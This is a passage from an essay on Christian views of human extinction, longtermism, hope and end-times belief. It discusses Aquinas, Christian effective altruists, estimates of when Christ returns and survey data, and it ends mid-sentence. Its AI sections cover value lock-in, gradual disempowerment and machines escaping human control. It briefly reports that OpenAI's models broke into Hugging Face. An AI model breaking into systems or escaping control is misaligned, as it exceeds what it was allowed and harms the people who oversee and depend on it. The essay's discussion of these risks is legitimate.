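Riedener leaves open what we should think if another intelligence replaced us. But if machines killed us, the people who released them without due care would fairly clearly be guilty of homicide, however impressive the civilisation that followed.

It is harder to judge a peaceful handover, in which people gradually stop having children and leave the world to machines they have built. Nobody would have killed anyone, but the human species would still have failed to continue itself, since machines are not children in Aquinas's sense. The handover might also be an act of pride, because people would be replacing God's choice of creature with their own. Riedener asks whether it would be prideful or whether improving on ourselves is within our proper powers.

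His argument from the image of God depends on whether a machine could know God. Aquinas believed that angels bear God's image too, so a creature needn't be human to bear it. But he believed that God creates each human intellect directly, because nothing physical could produce one. If he was right, engineers can't build a machine with an intellect, and a planet of brilliant machines would lack God's image, as the lizard's world does.

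A Christian who thinks God might give a machine an intellect would have to consider Riedener's further question of whether a more perfect form of reason would make the universe better. Even if it would, she would need another argument to show that people should let machines replace them. Christians have long believed that angels have better minds than ours, but they have not concluded that angels should replace humanity.

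## Should Christians be longtermists?

A Christian can accept a strict duty not to wipe out humanity and still spend her money and her career on people alive today. Longtermists want more from her because they think future people matter as much as we do, could far outnumber us, and have lives we can affect. Few Christians would deny that future people matter. But if Christ returns soon, there may never be many of them, and if God has already arranged how history turns out, we may be able to do little to change it.

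### Christian effective altruists

Much of this debate has taken place in EA for Christians, a network within the effective altruism movement. According to Christians for Impact's *Annual Conference*, the network is now a project of Christians for Impact, an American nonprofit that gives career advice and holds yearly conferences in Washington and London. J.D. Bauman leads both organisations.

In *Christianity & Existential Risk*, Wohlever Sánchez reports finding almost no Christian writing on the subject in 2017. He leaves questions about the Second Coming to theologians, but points out that if God's control of the world made it pointless to prevent extinction, it would also make it pointless to fight poverty, which the Bible plainly tells Christians to do.

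Seven years later the network still had not settled the matter. In its research agenda, the network (EACH, 2024) asks whether the Bible's descriptions of people alive at the end mean that humanity will not go extinct. It also asks whether God and humans might divide the work, so that people are responsible for relieving poverty but not for preventing improbable extinctions. That division would be hard to defend in the case of AI, because people are creating the danger themselves.

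*Effective Altruism and Religion*, edited by Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer, collects academic essays on where effective altruism agrees and disagrees with religious traditions, including Riedener's argument from Aquinas about extinction. Roser's own chapter, *Effective altruism as Egyptian gold for Christians* (2022), uses an image from Augustine, who said that Christians could take what was true from pagan philosophers, as the Israelites took gold from the Egyptians. Roser doesn't think Christians should accept everything effective altruists believe, but he thinks all of it would push them in the right direction, given how Christians actually behave.

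The network has since turned to AI. Christians for Impact's *AI Risk* (2025) is a guide for people who might work on the problem. The group tells readers who think God would not allow an AI catastrophe that he allowed the world wars and the bubonic plague, and that its case doesn't depend on extinction being possible. Parts of the guide are already out of date. In the spring of 2025 the group reported that experts saw no meaningful risk of existing systems escaping human control, but little more than a year later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

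Christians for Impact put AI on the programme of its Washington conference in November 2026. It also advertised a meeting on AI risk in San Francisco that autumn called *For Such a Time as This*, after Mordecai's words to Queen Esther.

Most of this activity is writing, advice and introductions, and the writers disagree. The research agenda lists an essay called "A Christian case against longtermism". In August 2025 the network's blog, *Christ and Counterfactuals*, ran a guest opinion on whether atheism inflates people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

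### Descendants like the stars

At the end of Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells his followers to make disciples of all nations and promises to be with them to the end of the age. Wygnański sees no time limit in this command. He thinks it could include trillions of people not yet born, and he imagines the saints, prayers and music the church may yet produce. He points out that Saint Peter could not have foreseen the basilica that now stands where he died.

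An open-ended command doesn't imply a long future, though. A teacher can tell her pupils to keep working until she comes back even if she plans to return soon. In Matthew 24:14 Jesus also says that the gospel will reach all the nations "and then the end will come", which sounds like a task people can finish. If the gospel only has to reach every people on earth, missionaries may be close to finishing, and Christians for Impact expects AI to help them translate the Bible. If every new generation has to hear it too, the task never ends, and we can't use it to estimate how long history will last.

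God's promise to Abraham of descendants as numerous as the stars looks more like a prediction, but the literal reading that Wygnański suggests would require one person for every star. Two trillion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each would contain 2 × 10^23 stars. About 130 million people are born each year. At that rate, it would take more than a million billion years to produce that many people, about 100,000 times the age of the universe.

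Biblical writers understood God's promise to Abraham more modestly. In Deuteronomy 1:10, Moses tells the Israelites that God has already made them as numerous as the stars, and the writer of Hebrews also treats the promise as kept. Only a few thousand stars are visible on a clear night. God was presumably promising Abraham more descendants than he could count.

### Two thousand years of waiting

The YouTube channel Apologetics Squared gives a different argument for a long future in a video that Christians for Impact sponsored and Bauman shared on the Effective Altruism Forum. The presenter begins with the practical worry that if a Christian spends her money on future people and Christ returns first, she will have neglected real people for the sake of people who never exist.

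The presenter argues that Christians shouldn't spend everything on the present, because they don't know how much time is left. In a video game the presenter played, a warning appeared when only five turns remained, and the best strategy was then to spend all the gold at once. Christians have no such warning. When Jesus tells his followers to be ready, the presenter takes him to mean that their souls should be in order, which doesn't stop them from paying for a programme to deflect meteors. Medieval Christians also worked for the future, building cathedrals they would never see finished.

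One of the parables in the video supports this case more than the presenter notices. In Matthew 25, ten virgins take their lamps to meet a bridegroom, but only five bring spare oil. The bridegroom is late, and the other five run out. These foolish virgins would have been fine if he had come at once, but they hadn't prepared for a long wait.

The presenter then argues that Christ probably won't return for centuries, while advising viewers to take this "with a grain of salt". In the presenter's example, Alice thinks Christ could return at any moment, while Bob, a postmillennialist, thinks he won't return until the gospel has transformed the world. If someone had asked them every year for the past 2,000 years whether Christ would come that year, Alice would have said "he might" each time, and Bob would have said no and been right.

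We can put numbers on this. Suppose we begin by thinking that Alice and Bob are equally likely to be right, and that Alice puts the chance of Christ's return at 0.1 per cent a year. On her view, the chance of 2,000 years without a return was:

0.999^2000 ≈ 13.5 per cent

Bob was certain of it. Our confidence in his view should therefore rise from 50 per cent to:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135) ≈ 88 per cent

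Alice could have picked a different figure, but that would only give her a different problem.

| Alice's yearly chance of a return | Confidence in Bob's view after 2,000 years | Average further wait if Alice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 100% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 88% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 55% | 10,000 years |

If her figure is high, the delay counts heavily against her. If it is low, she should expect a long wait too.

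For longtermism, the last column matters more than the middle one. At 0.1 per cent a year, Alice should expect another thousand years of history on average. At the present birth rate, that means 130 billion more people, more than the 117 billion who have ever lived. A project that will bring benefits in a century has about a 90 per cent chance of doing so before Christ returns. Alice can therefore care a good deal about future people without agreeing with Bob. But 130 billion is about a millionth of Riedener's 100 million billion, so her longtermism would mostly concern the next few thousand years.

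### Can a fixed date have a yearly chance?

In Acts 1:7 Jesus says that the Father has set the times by his own authority. Even if God has already chosen the date, Alice can speak of a chance of 0.1 per cent a year, because her percentage would describe her own ignorance and wouldn't imply that God leaves the date to chance. Similarly, the cards in a shuffled pack are in a fixed order, but a player can still say that the top one has a one in four chance of being a heart.

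But nobody knows which dates God was choosing among, whereas the card player knows what is in the pack. God presumably also had reasons for his choice, so the years may not be alike. If he is waiting for the gospel to reach every nation, a return in the year 100 was much less likely than one today. Alice could object that she has made one prediction, which is still open, rather than 2,000 that failed.

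Her objection doesn't change the calculation, which depends only on how much confidence she originally placed in dates that have now passed. At 0.1 per cent a year, that was 86.5 per cent, and the result would be the same if she had spread it unevenly over the same centuries. But if she meant that she had no idea when Christ would return, she never placed any particular amount of confidence in those dates, and we can't do the calculation. So the problem with the argument is its starting numbers, whether or not God had fixed the date.

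The delay also supports views that the presenter doesn't hold, such as the view that Christ will never return. Someone who believes that has also been right every year that Christ would not return. If we had started by giving that view, Alice's and Bob's a probability of one third each, we would now give 47 per cent to that view, 47 per cent to Bob's and 6 per cent to Alice's. A Christian may have other grounds for being sure that Christ will come, but she can't then present the delay as purely favourable to her side.

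The long wait for Christ's return so far does not show that the remaining wait will be long. Someone who believed that Christ would return soon after the Jews regained a state in Israel would have correctly predicted, every year until 1948, that he would not return that year, but might now expect him very soon.

The presenter's other calculation puts the median date at about AD 4000. If Christ came in two years' time, 99.9 per cent of the wait would already be over, and if he came in two million years, only 0.1 per cent would be. Either would be surprising, and the least surprising guess is that we are halfway through. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made his name with similar reasoning about how long the Berlin Wall would stand. It implies about a 5 per cent chance of Christ's return in the next century:

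100 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 4.8 per cent

A Christian who reasoned this way in the year 1000 would have estimated a date around 2000. The estimate keeps moving later because it is based only on the length of the wait so far, and most Christians think they know more than that about God's plans.

The presenter's simplest argument is better than either calculation. Christians who set something aside for later generations at any time in the past 2,000 years turned out to be right to do so.

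### The neighbour on the road

Joe Carter complained that longtermists neglect the poor in Religion & Liberty Online, which is published by the Acton Institute, a Christian think tank that favours free markets. He was responding to reports of a 2015 conference at which several effective altruists called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with the risk of extinction. They had in mind calculations like Nick Bostrom's, which estimated that the future could hold 10^54 years of human life. Even if that estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he reasoned, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

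The view Carter attacked had support among the movement's leaders. Riedener cites a 2018 survey in which they rated work on the far future as 33 times more effective than work on poverty.

Christian effective altruists usually answer that they do both. One of them, replying in Juicy Ecumenism's *Christianity Versus Effective Altruism* (2023), affirms that Christians must still care for their own families and churches, and says that charities the movement supports have saved hundreds of thousands of people from diseases such as malaria. This is a good defence of effective altruism, but it doesn't answer Carter's complaint that people were losing interest in malaria.

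Alice has a better answer. If the expected number of future people is 130 billion, Bostrom's tiny cut in the risk would save about a billionth of one life. She could therefore accept his method and still give to the poor, as long as she gives no weight at all to a future as large as his. Even a very small chance of such a future would restore his conclusion, and to resist it she would then need to share Carter's suspicion of the whole method.

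In Christianity Today, Maaike Harmsen asks whether the good Samaritan considered if helping the wounded man was the most effective use of his time and money. He didn't, and he was right not to, since the man was lying in front of him. But a donor can't learn from the parable how to choose among a million strangers she will never meet. The Samaritan also thought ahead a little when he promised to pay the innkeeper for any further expenses. People who try to prevent a catastrophe are doing the kind of work Martin Luther King called for in 1967, when he said that playing the Samaritan was only a beginning and that "the whole Jericho road must be transformed" so that robbers would stop beating travellers.

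Harmsen also worries that distant goals can seem to justify any means, as Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX illustrates. She cites Time's reporting that leading effective altruists ignored repeated warnings about him, perhaps because they did not want to lose his millions.

A Christian longtermist can reply that Aquinas's moral rules already forbid fraud. But the law forbade it too, and that didn't stop Bankman-Fried. Rules are easiest to break for someone who thinks the whole future depends on his success. Churches that hid abuse to protect their mission gave in to a similar temptation without any theory about distant generations. Christians would need auditors and outside critics as well as good doctrine. Belief in providence might also help, since someone who doesn't think everything depends on her has less excuse for cheating.

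### What would a Christian longtermist work on?

In *Christians and effective altruism*, Ozy Brennan extends the objection about preventing extinction to longtermism as a whole. Secular people think nobody else is guiding the world, but if God has guaranteed a wonderful future, it matters much less whether we try to shape it.

In *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change*, Bauman says the core contribution of the book he wrote with Roser and David Zhang is its "translation" of the movement's ideas for Christians. Brennan objects, roughly, that the three translated too faithfully and ended up with the same priorities as atheists. The three cite the theologian N. T. Wright, who thinks God's new creation will fulfil our efforts to build a better world and not simply replace them. Brennan replies that there will be no malaria in the new creation either, so Wright's view gives Christians no reason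 to prefer improving political institutions to handing out bed nets.

Even if God has guaranteed humanity's survival, on most readings he hasn't promised to spare us centuries of tyranny or poverty. Brennan largely agrees, and suggests that Christians work to improve the future and leave humanity's survival to God.

One such cause is value lock-in, in which a government or an AI system fixes a society's values so firmly that later generations can't change them. Christians for Impact fears that AI could do this with un-Christian values, or help a dictatorship to watch, censor and outwit its opponents indefinitely. On Alice's figure, such a regime would last for a thousand years on average before Christ returned to end it. Christians should fear locking in their own values as well. Christian rulers punished heretics for centuries, and few believers today would want AI to have made those rulers'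 policies permanent.

Another risk is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over jobs and decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. This could happen without any AI rebelling, because companies and governments that kept humans in charge would lose to rivals that didn't. Christians for Impact also describes an "intelligence curse", by analogy with countries that rely on oil income. A state that earned its revenue from AI would depend less on its citizens' work, and so have less reason to educate or listen to them.

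This change of priorities makes less difference for AI than Brennan implies, because engineers who learn how to keep a powerful system under human control reduce the risks of both extinction and disempowerment. The change would make more difference for asteroids because, as Brennan says, God can make sure that none large enough to kill everyone is headed for Earth.

Brennan also thinks Christians should be more sympathetic to patient longtermism, which means building a movement, doing research, and investing money to give away decades or centuries from now. That makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is impossible and sees no emergency. But Christians have their own reason not to wait too long. If the chance of Christ's return is 0.1 per cent a year, there is a 26 per cent chance that he will return before a fund set to pay out in 300 years can do so, whereas a malaria net bought today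 will probably be in use within months.

Brennan's last suggestion is to guide and preserve the church, which has outlasted almost every other human institution. Brennan's own objection applies here too. If a promise makes it pointless to protect humanity, Jesus's promise in Matthew 16:18 should also make it pointless to protect the church.

But the promise doesn't cover every part of the church. In Revelation 2:5 Christ warns the Christians of Ephesus that he will remove their lampstand unless they repent, and Christianity later nearly disappeared from the part of North Africa where Augustine had been a bishop. Keeping a church alive in one country, or keeping it honest, could make a difference for centuries. A Christian friend of Brennan's thinks one of the best causes for effective altruists might be healing the Great Schism, the split between the Catholic and Orthodox churches usually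 dated to 1054.

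## How does Christian hope differ from optimism?

Healing the Great Schism or getting rival governments to agree on AI could take longer than a lifetime, and either effort might fail. Christians often say that hope keeps people working at such tasks, and that it differs from optimism.

An optimist thinks things will probably go well, which is an estimate that can be right or wrong. Someone who thinks there is a ten per cent chance that AI will kill everyone is an optimist in this sense, because she thinks humanity will probably survive.

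In *Hope without Optimism* (2015), the Marxist literary critic Terry Eagleton describes optimists as people whose temperament keeps them cheerful whatever the facts. In a passage that Commonweal quotes, he says that expecting a good result because you are an optimist is like "believing that all will be well because you are an Albanian". In his view, hope needs reasons but doesn't depend on success. He writes that even if justice never prevails, a life spent seeking it "remains a creditable one".

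A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books notes that Eagleton accuses optimists both of ignoring the evidence and of holding a theory that progress is inevitable. It is hard to see how one person could be guilty of both. Neither charge applies to an engineer who has studied AI safety research and concluded that the risk of extinction is small, even if she is mistaken.

### Difficult but possible

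Thomas Aquinas discusses hope as a feeling in *The irascible passions, and first, of hope and despair*, a question of the *Summa Theologiae*. He says we hope for something good in the future that is difficult but possible to get. Even animals feel this kind of hope, which is why a dog chases a hare only when the hare is near enough to catch. Drunk people are full of hope too, because wine makes them bold and they overlook dangers, so feeling hopeful is no sign that things will go well.

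The Christian virtue of hope relies on God's help. In *Hope, considered in itself*, Aquinas says that its chief object is eternal happiness with God, and that Christians may hope for other goods as far as these serve that end. Because we love other people, we can hope for them as we do for ourselves. We may also rely on human helpers, provided we treat them as secondary causes. So a Christian can hope that humanity will survive AI and place some of that hope in engineers and diplomats.

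Hope depends much less on the odds than optimism does. A patient with one chance in twenty of recovering has no grounds for optimism, but she can hope to recover. Certainty can also rule out hope. *Revisiting Aquinas on the Passion of Despair* gives the example of tomorrow's sunrise, which we don't hope for because we take it more or less for granted. Someone who is just as sure that humanity will survive, and expects no trouble, isn't hoping for its survival either.

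Aquinas considers the objection that hope makes people feel secure and therefore careless. He replies that security causes carelessness only when it makes a good seem less difficult to attain, and that it then weakens hope too. Paul was certain that everyone on his ship would live, but getting them ashore was still hard, so he still had something to hope for.

### Presumption

Presumption means taking rescue for granted. In *Of Presumption*, Aquinas describes two forms. Some people attempt things beyond their power, usually for glory, and they especially like novelties because these win more admiration. Others expect God to give them something he won't, such as pardon without repentance.

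Suppose a chief executive hears that her company's next AI system may kill everyone. She has no method for controlling it but goes ahead because she trusts her team to think of one. She is presuming on human powers. A churchgoer on her board votes with her because he is sure God would never let humanity die out, and he is presuming on God.

The board member expects God to protect him from the results of his recklessness, but has no intention of giving it up, like a sinner who wants pardon without repenting. This is a mistake whether or not God has promised that humanity will survive. Aquinas says that such a person hopes for too little from God. The board member hasn't considered that God might help him to stop being reckless.

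In *The future of humanity*, an article on existential risk for the Uniting Church in Australia, Williams quotes a similar warning from the New Testament scholar Robyn Whitaker: "Christian hope is not saying, 'God will fix it'."

### Despair

Despair means giving up on a good because it seems impossible to attain. In *Of Despair*, Aquinas calls it a sin when it rests on a false belief about God, for example that he refuses to forgive people who repent. He traces it to sloth, by which he means a sadness that weighs down the spirit, and warns that people who lose hope stop doing good. A student despairs in this way if she hears that AI may kill everyone, drops out of her course and decides that nothing she does matters. People who despair may also keep working. An engineer who thinks disaster is certain might take a well-paid job at a careless laboratory, reasoning that somebody will build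 the system anyway.

Aquinas considers despair a sin, but he makes an exception for a doctor who despairs of healing a patient, because the cure may be beyond her ability. A researcher who concludes that nobody can align a superintelligence has made the same kind of judgement. She may be wrong about the technology, but her conclusion doesn't mean she has stopped trusting God.

Aquinas thinks presumption is less serious than despair, because it is more in God's nature to show mercy than to punish. Presumption could have worse effects on AI development, though, because people who presume keep building, while many who despair withdraw.

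In *Meditation on Hope*, the introduction to his *Theology of Hope* (1964), the German Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann says that presumption means assuming too early that God's promise has come true, while despair means assuming too early that it never will. In both cases, he thought, people stop moving towards what God has promised.

### Ratzinger against the perfect society

Joseph Ratzinger spent much of his career arguing that Christians should not place their hope in a perfect future society. He returned to the subject as Pope Benedict XVI in the encyclical *Spe Salvi* (2007), which argues that modern people have transferred their hope from God to progress. Francis Bacon expected science to restore the mastery over nature that Adam had lost, and Marx expected a revolution to put everything right. Benedict replies that technical knowledge accumulates but goodness does not, since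 every generation has to make its own free choices. He quotes Theodor Adorno's remark that progress leads from the sling to the atom bomb.

Benedict concludes that nobody can honestly promise a better world that will last forever. An arrangement that could guarantee one would take away people's freedom, and so it wouldn't be good. This is a strong argument against using AI to lock in a society's values, even Christian ones. The argument doesn't count against a guarantee of human survival, because people can survive and still be free to behave badly.

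Benedict may underrate how well good laws preserve moral progress. Most people today, for example, don't need anyone to persuade them that slavery is wrong. But he accepts that good institutions help later generations, and denies only that they are enough.

He also complains that the perfect society never arrives. It "may be a hope for a future generation, but not for me". He thinks people who hope only for what politics can deliver eventually tire or become fanatics.

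Benedict wants Christians to work for a better world and to struggle against what Kant called the "perverse end" of all things. Kant meant a reign of fear and self-interest after people had turned against Christianity, not extinction. But Benedict also says that science can destroy mankind unless something outside science steers it.

### Moltmann against the world as it is

Moltmann, who came to faith as a prisoner of war, was more worried about Christians who expected too little. He thought they had treated the last things as events at the far end of history and accepted the world as they found it. He believed that by raising the crucified Jesus, God showed what he intends to do for the whole creation. Anyone who trusts that promise will see how far the present world falls short of it and want to change the world.

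Benedict's warning would apply to a developer who promises that superintelligence will bring paradise, and Moltmann's to a congregation that prays for heaven but has never asked its government what it is doing about AI.

Moltmann also thinks fear is useful. In *Ethics of Hope*, he compares it to an early warning system, because it moves people to avert a danger while there is still time. He says the real enemy of hope is lethargy.

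Moltmann (2013) does not claim to know that humanity will survive. He thinks our ignorance is good, since "if we would know that we shall survive, we would also do nothing". In his view, we must act as though the future of life depends on us, and at the same time trust that we and our children will live. He is probably wrong that people who knew the outcome would do nothing, since Paul knew it and still kept the sailors on board.

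Moltmann built his theology on God's promises but did not count human survival among them. According to *The Problem with Moltmann*, God has promised the final kingdom, but in nearer matters he has promised only possibilities. The essay objects that this leaves the meaning of hope for this world unclear. That objection seems fair when applied to Moltmann's trust that our children will survive. If neither a promise nor evidence supports that trust, it is hard to distinguish from the optimism that Eagleton mocks.

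### A claim from eternity

Peter Wygnański, whose 2022 essay started the argument about the creeds on the Effective Altruism Forum, turned to Ratzinger in a 2024 article for the journal *New Blackfriars*. He wanted to know why people who agree they should protect distant generations so rarely make sacrifices for them.

In a related talk, *Why secular hope struggles to promote taking responsibility for the long-term future*, he gives an example in which self-interest was enough. In the summer of 1858 the stench of sewage in the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament. The members feared disease, so they had sewers built, which still benefit London.

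Distant generations can't usually rely on such luck. Wygnański's article goes through four motives and finds each of them weak:

- Self-interest does not help, because people in the distant future can do nothing for us.
- Sympathy is hard to feel for people we can't picture and who may never exist.
- Loyalty to a group fades as the group grows to include everyone who will ever live.
- Moral principles lead to puzzles, such as how people who do not exist can have rights, and people who are unsure of a duty are less willing to pay for it.

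Ratzinger compared a perfect future society to the fruit just out of Tantalus's reach in the Greek myth, because such a society always belongs to people who come later. Wygnański argues that eternity is different because it is God's own life, which people can begin to share now, rather than a later period of history. Ratzinger also believed that human beings form one body in Christ, and that nobody takes their final place in it until the whole body is complete. A Christian who believes this already has a bond with people who will live in a thousand years, much as she has with the dead. Wygnański hopes to explain how she could come to feel a duty to them, not to prove that she has one.

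Wygnański's argument may be least necessary for AI. If Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade is right, most people alive today have the same sort of reason to act as members of Parliament had in 1858. The argument matters more for dangers that will arrive after everyone now living has died. Even for those dangers, belonging to one body may not be enough to move people, since Christians often neglect living strangers who they believe belong to the same body.

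A deeper difficulty is that if humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later will never belong to Christ's body or have any claim on us. The bond that Wygnański describes is a good reason not to leave our descendants a ruined planet, but a weaker reason to make sure that we have descendants. To show why humanity should continue, he needs something more, such as his earlier idea that God has given humanity a calling that it could fail to fulfil.

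### Is hope like insurance?

Christian hope is supposed to survive any disaster, so it might make believers less careful to prevent one, just as a homeowner with generous fire insurance may check the wiring less often. Aquinas unintentionally gives this worry some support when he says that to someone who longs for something great, all lesser things seem small. He meant that they seem less difficult, but believers might also come to see humanity's survival as less important.

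The comparison with insurance is weaker when other people are in danger. A mother who is sure her son would go to heaven still pulls him out of the road, because she loves him and wants him to live. But an indestructible hope could make her work less urgently against a more distant danger.

Benedict claims that such a hope stops people from tiring, which would have the opposite effect. Which effect is larger may depend on how long the work takes. Suppose a frightened campaigner does one and a half times as much work each year as a hopeful one, but has a 10 per cent chance of giving up for good at the end of each year, compared with 3 per cent for the hopeful one. The table shows how much work each would do on average, measured in years of the hopeful campaigner's work.

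| Length of the campaign | Frightened campaigner | Hopeful campaigner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 10 years | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| 30 years | 14.4 | 20.0 |

These rates are invented, and only surveys and experiments could show how believers behave. But if the next few years will decide what happens with AI, a frightened, exhausted person may achieve more than a calm, steady one, whereas hope is more useful if the work takes decades. People can also be both hopeful and afraid, which Moltmann's account of Christian hope allows.

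### Hoping while expecting extinction

A believer who puts the chance of extinction at 90 per cent is a pessimist, but she still thinks survival is possible, so by Aquinas's definition she can hope for it and work for it.

A Christian who thinks human survival is impossible can't hope for it, just as a doctor can't hope to cure a patient she knows is dying. She can still hope that God will give eternal life to her and to everyone else. Aquinas notes that despairing of one thing may strengthen hope for another. Soldiers who see no chance of escape fight harder because they hope to avenge their deaths.

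She could still be wrong to give up on survival. A doctor who abandons a patient she could have cured has failed him, even if her despair was not a sin. Nobody has shown that alignment is impossible, or that companies and governments can't stop in time. And if she thinks Paul was passing on a promise that people will be alive when Christ returns, then by expecting extinction first she is expecting God to break his word, which is close to the false belief about God that Aquinas condemns.

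Good doctors stay with patients they can't cure. Pope Benedict XVI's example of hope in a collapsing world is Augustine, who served the people of Hippo while Roman rule in North Africa was falling apart and died in 430 with the Vandals besieging the city. Benedict says such work makes sense "even if outwardly we achieve nothing".

Augustine did achieve something, because people elsewhere went on reading his books. Human extinction would leave no readers, so a believer who was sure it was coming would have little reason to write for later generations or to begin research that needed decades. She would still have good reason to feed people, sit with the frightened and make peace with an estranged brother.

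## Does end-times belief weaken public support for prevention?

Gordon Kaufman feared that people who expect God to prevent the worst will do too little to prevent it themselves. Émile Torres argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that belief in a prophesied end of the world leads people to dismiss catastrophic risks. Both are claims about how believers behave, so surveys can at least partly test them. Most of the surveys come from the United States, and several concern climate change.

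### How many people expect the end?

In April 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 10,156 American adults whether "we are living in the end times". Thirty-nine per cent said yes, as did 47 per cent of Christians (Alper 2022, *How Religion Intersects With Americans’ Views on the Environment*).

Many of these people don't expect to see the end themselves. According to Pew Research Center's *About four-in-ten U.S. adults*, 55 per cent of the same sample said Jesus will return to earth someday, but only 10 per cent thought he would definitely or probably do so in their lifetime. In 2009, 11 per cent of 1,600 people told LifeWay Research, a Christian polling organisation, that the world would end in their lifetime (Baptist Standard, *End of the world?*, 2009).

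The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues recently got a much higher figure, 28.9 per cent (Felton, *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, 2026). Americans may have become gloomier since 2009, but Billet's team also recruited people from particular religious groups, so their sample doesn't represent the country. Billet explained in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people took the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others took it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia. The share who expect to see humanity die out must therefore be smaller than 28.9 per cent.

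*Beliefs about human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) reports an international web survey in which 45 per cent of almost 600 people said that humans will become extinct. Many of them thought this would take 500 to 1,000 years, and others 5,000 or more. Secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction, which would make sense if Protestants expected Christ to return first. People who thought humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect extinction, but so were people who think about the future a lot. These findings don't show who would support efforts to prevent extinction.

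### Five beliefs about the end

Billet suspected that earlier researchers had asked too simple a question. Two people who both think the end is near may want very different things from their government if one believes it because of climate change and the other because of Revelation.

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) used six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada to develop a 25-item questionnaire. They gave it to 1,409 Americans who were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims or not religious. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

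Each person answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme actions to deal with it: spending 10 per cent of America's GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

The questionnaire measures five beliefs, and each of them predicted something about how people responded.

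| Belief | What people with higher scores think | How they tended to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The end is coming soon | Saw more risk and supported extreme action more |
| Human cause | People will bring it about | Saw more risk and supported extreme action more |
| Divine cause | God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Supported extreme action less |
| Personal control | They can influence how it happens | Tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |
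| Feeling about the end | It will be a good thing | Tolerated more risk and supported extreme action more |

People who thought the world would end soon were more willing than others to take drastic action, while those who believed God would cause the end were less willing. Together, the five beliefs accounted for roughly 15 per cent of the differences in how severe people thought a risk was and about 16 per cent of the differences in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). That is a sizeable link for a survey of this kind, but it leaves most of the differences unexplained.

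A single believer can hold some beliefs that favour action and others that discourage it. Evangelicals scored higher than the other Christian groups on believing that the end is close and that God will cause it, and Muslims scored highest of all on both. We therefore can't tell from these results whether an evangelical who expects God to end the world next year would be more or less willing to act than an atheist. Someone who thinks God works through secondary causes could also agree both that God will end the world and that people will. Most participants, religious or not, thought humans have a part in what happens to the species.

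The last row of the table puzzled the researchers, since people who welcome the end have an obvious reason not to prevent it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses* that religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not explain the results. Some people who welcome the end may like the extreme actions for their own sake. Anyone who hopes for a transformed world may find the overthrow of the social order attractive whether or not it makes a pandemic less likely.

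This is a problem for the whole measure of support, which relies on three extreme actions. Ten per cent of GDP is about $3 trillion a year, and most people who want safer AI don't want martial law. A churchgoer who rejects all three actions might still support independent inspectors in every AI company. The divine-cause result therefore shows less support for emergency measures, but not necessarily for prevention in general.

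The paper's abstract and the universities' summaries describe the five kinds of risk together, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for technology. With five groups, only about 280 people would have answered about technological risks, spread across six religious groups. Even a clear result would partly reflect their views on disinformation, because the technological risks included both AI and disinformation.

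### The Second Coming and the climate

The best-known evidence for Torres's view comes from an older paper, *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, in which Barker and Bearce (2013) argued that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices now for later benefits. They used a 2007 national survey in which 56 per cent of the Americans surveyed said that Jesus will return to earth someday.

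The survey also asked how strongly people agreed that global warming requires immediate government action. HuffPost's *Climate Change Study* reports that belief in the Second Coming lowered the probability of strongly agreeing by more than 12 per cent and raised the probability of disagreeing by more than 10 per cent. The two political scientists controlled for political ideology, views of the Bible's authority, demographic differences and climate scepticism.

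Their question probably does not single out people who expect the future to be short. In *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, published by Religion & Liberty Online, Joe Carter objects that the Nicene Creed says Christ will come again, so the question covers almost every orthodox Christian who has ever lived. Pew's figures support him. Of the 55 per cent who expect Jesus to return, fewer than one in five think it is likely to happen in their lifetime. The rest have as much reason as anyone else to worry about the next fifty years.

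Carter also disputes the assumption that nonbelievers expect humanity to last forever. He says most of them expect it to die out, and Tonn's survey gives him some support. But this objection is weaker, because someone who expects extinction in 5,000 years still has plenty of time to benefit from a cooler planet.

In Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*, a researcher who spent 14 months interviewing conservative Christians points out another problem. The survey asked people to agree with several claims at once, namely that warming is a problem, that government should deal with it immediately, and that the reason is to prevent devastation and "catastrophic loss of life". Many of the Christians interviewed distrusted the government, which they blamed for taking prayer out of schools. In all nine focus groups, people thought scientists were predicting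 an apocalypse, and they rejected this because they believed the Bible says how the world will end. Someone with either attitude could disagree with the survey statement without being indifferent to the future.

Some interviewees showed some of the apathy that Barker and Bearce describe. Julie, from a Pentecostal church where the pastor preached that the last days had come, said she didn't want polar bears to die, but that their deaths were part of "the world coming to an end like it's supposed to". She thought money spent on research was wasted. People who expected Christ to return but didn't think they were living in the last days mostly disagreed with that attitude. One of them, Jessa, said that "the Bible didn't tell us to be stupid". Most of the people interviewed still planned for the future by keeping bank accounts and sending their children to college.

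Pew's survey lets us compare these two kinds of believer with much larger numbers. Among people who think we are living in the end times, 51 per cent called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 62 per cent of those who don't. But Alper also separates out the premillennialists, by which Pew means end-times believers who expect the world to get worse until Jesus returns. They make up 14 per cent of adults, and only 40 per cent of them were as concerned. The other end-times believers make up 25 per cent of adults, so their figure must be about:

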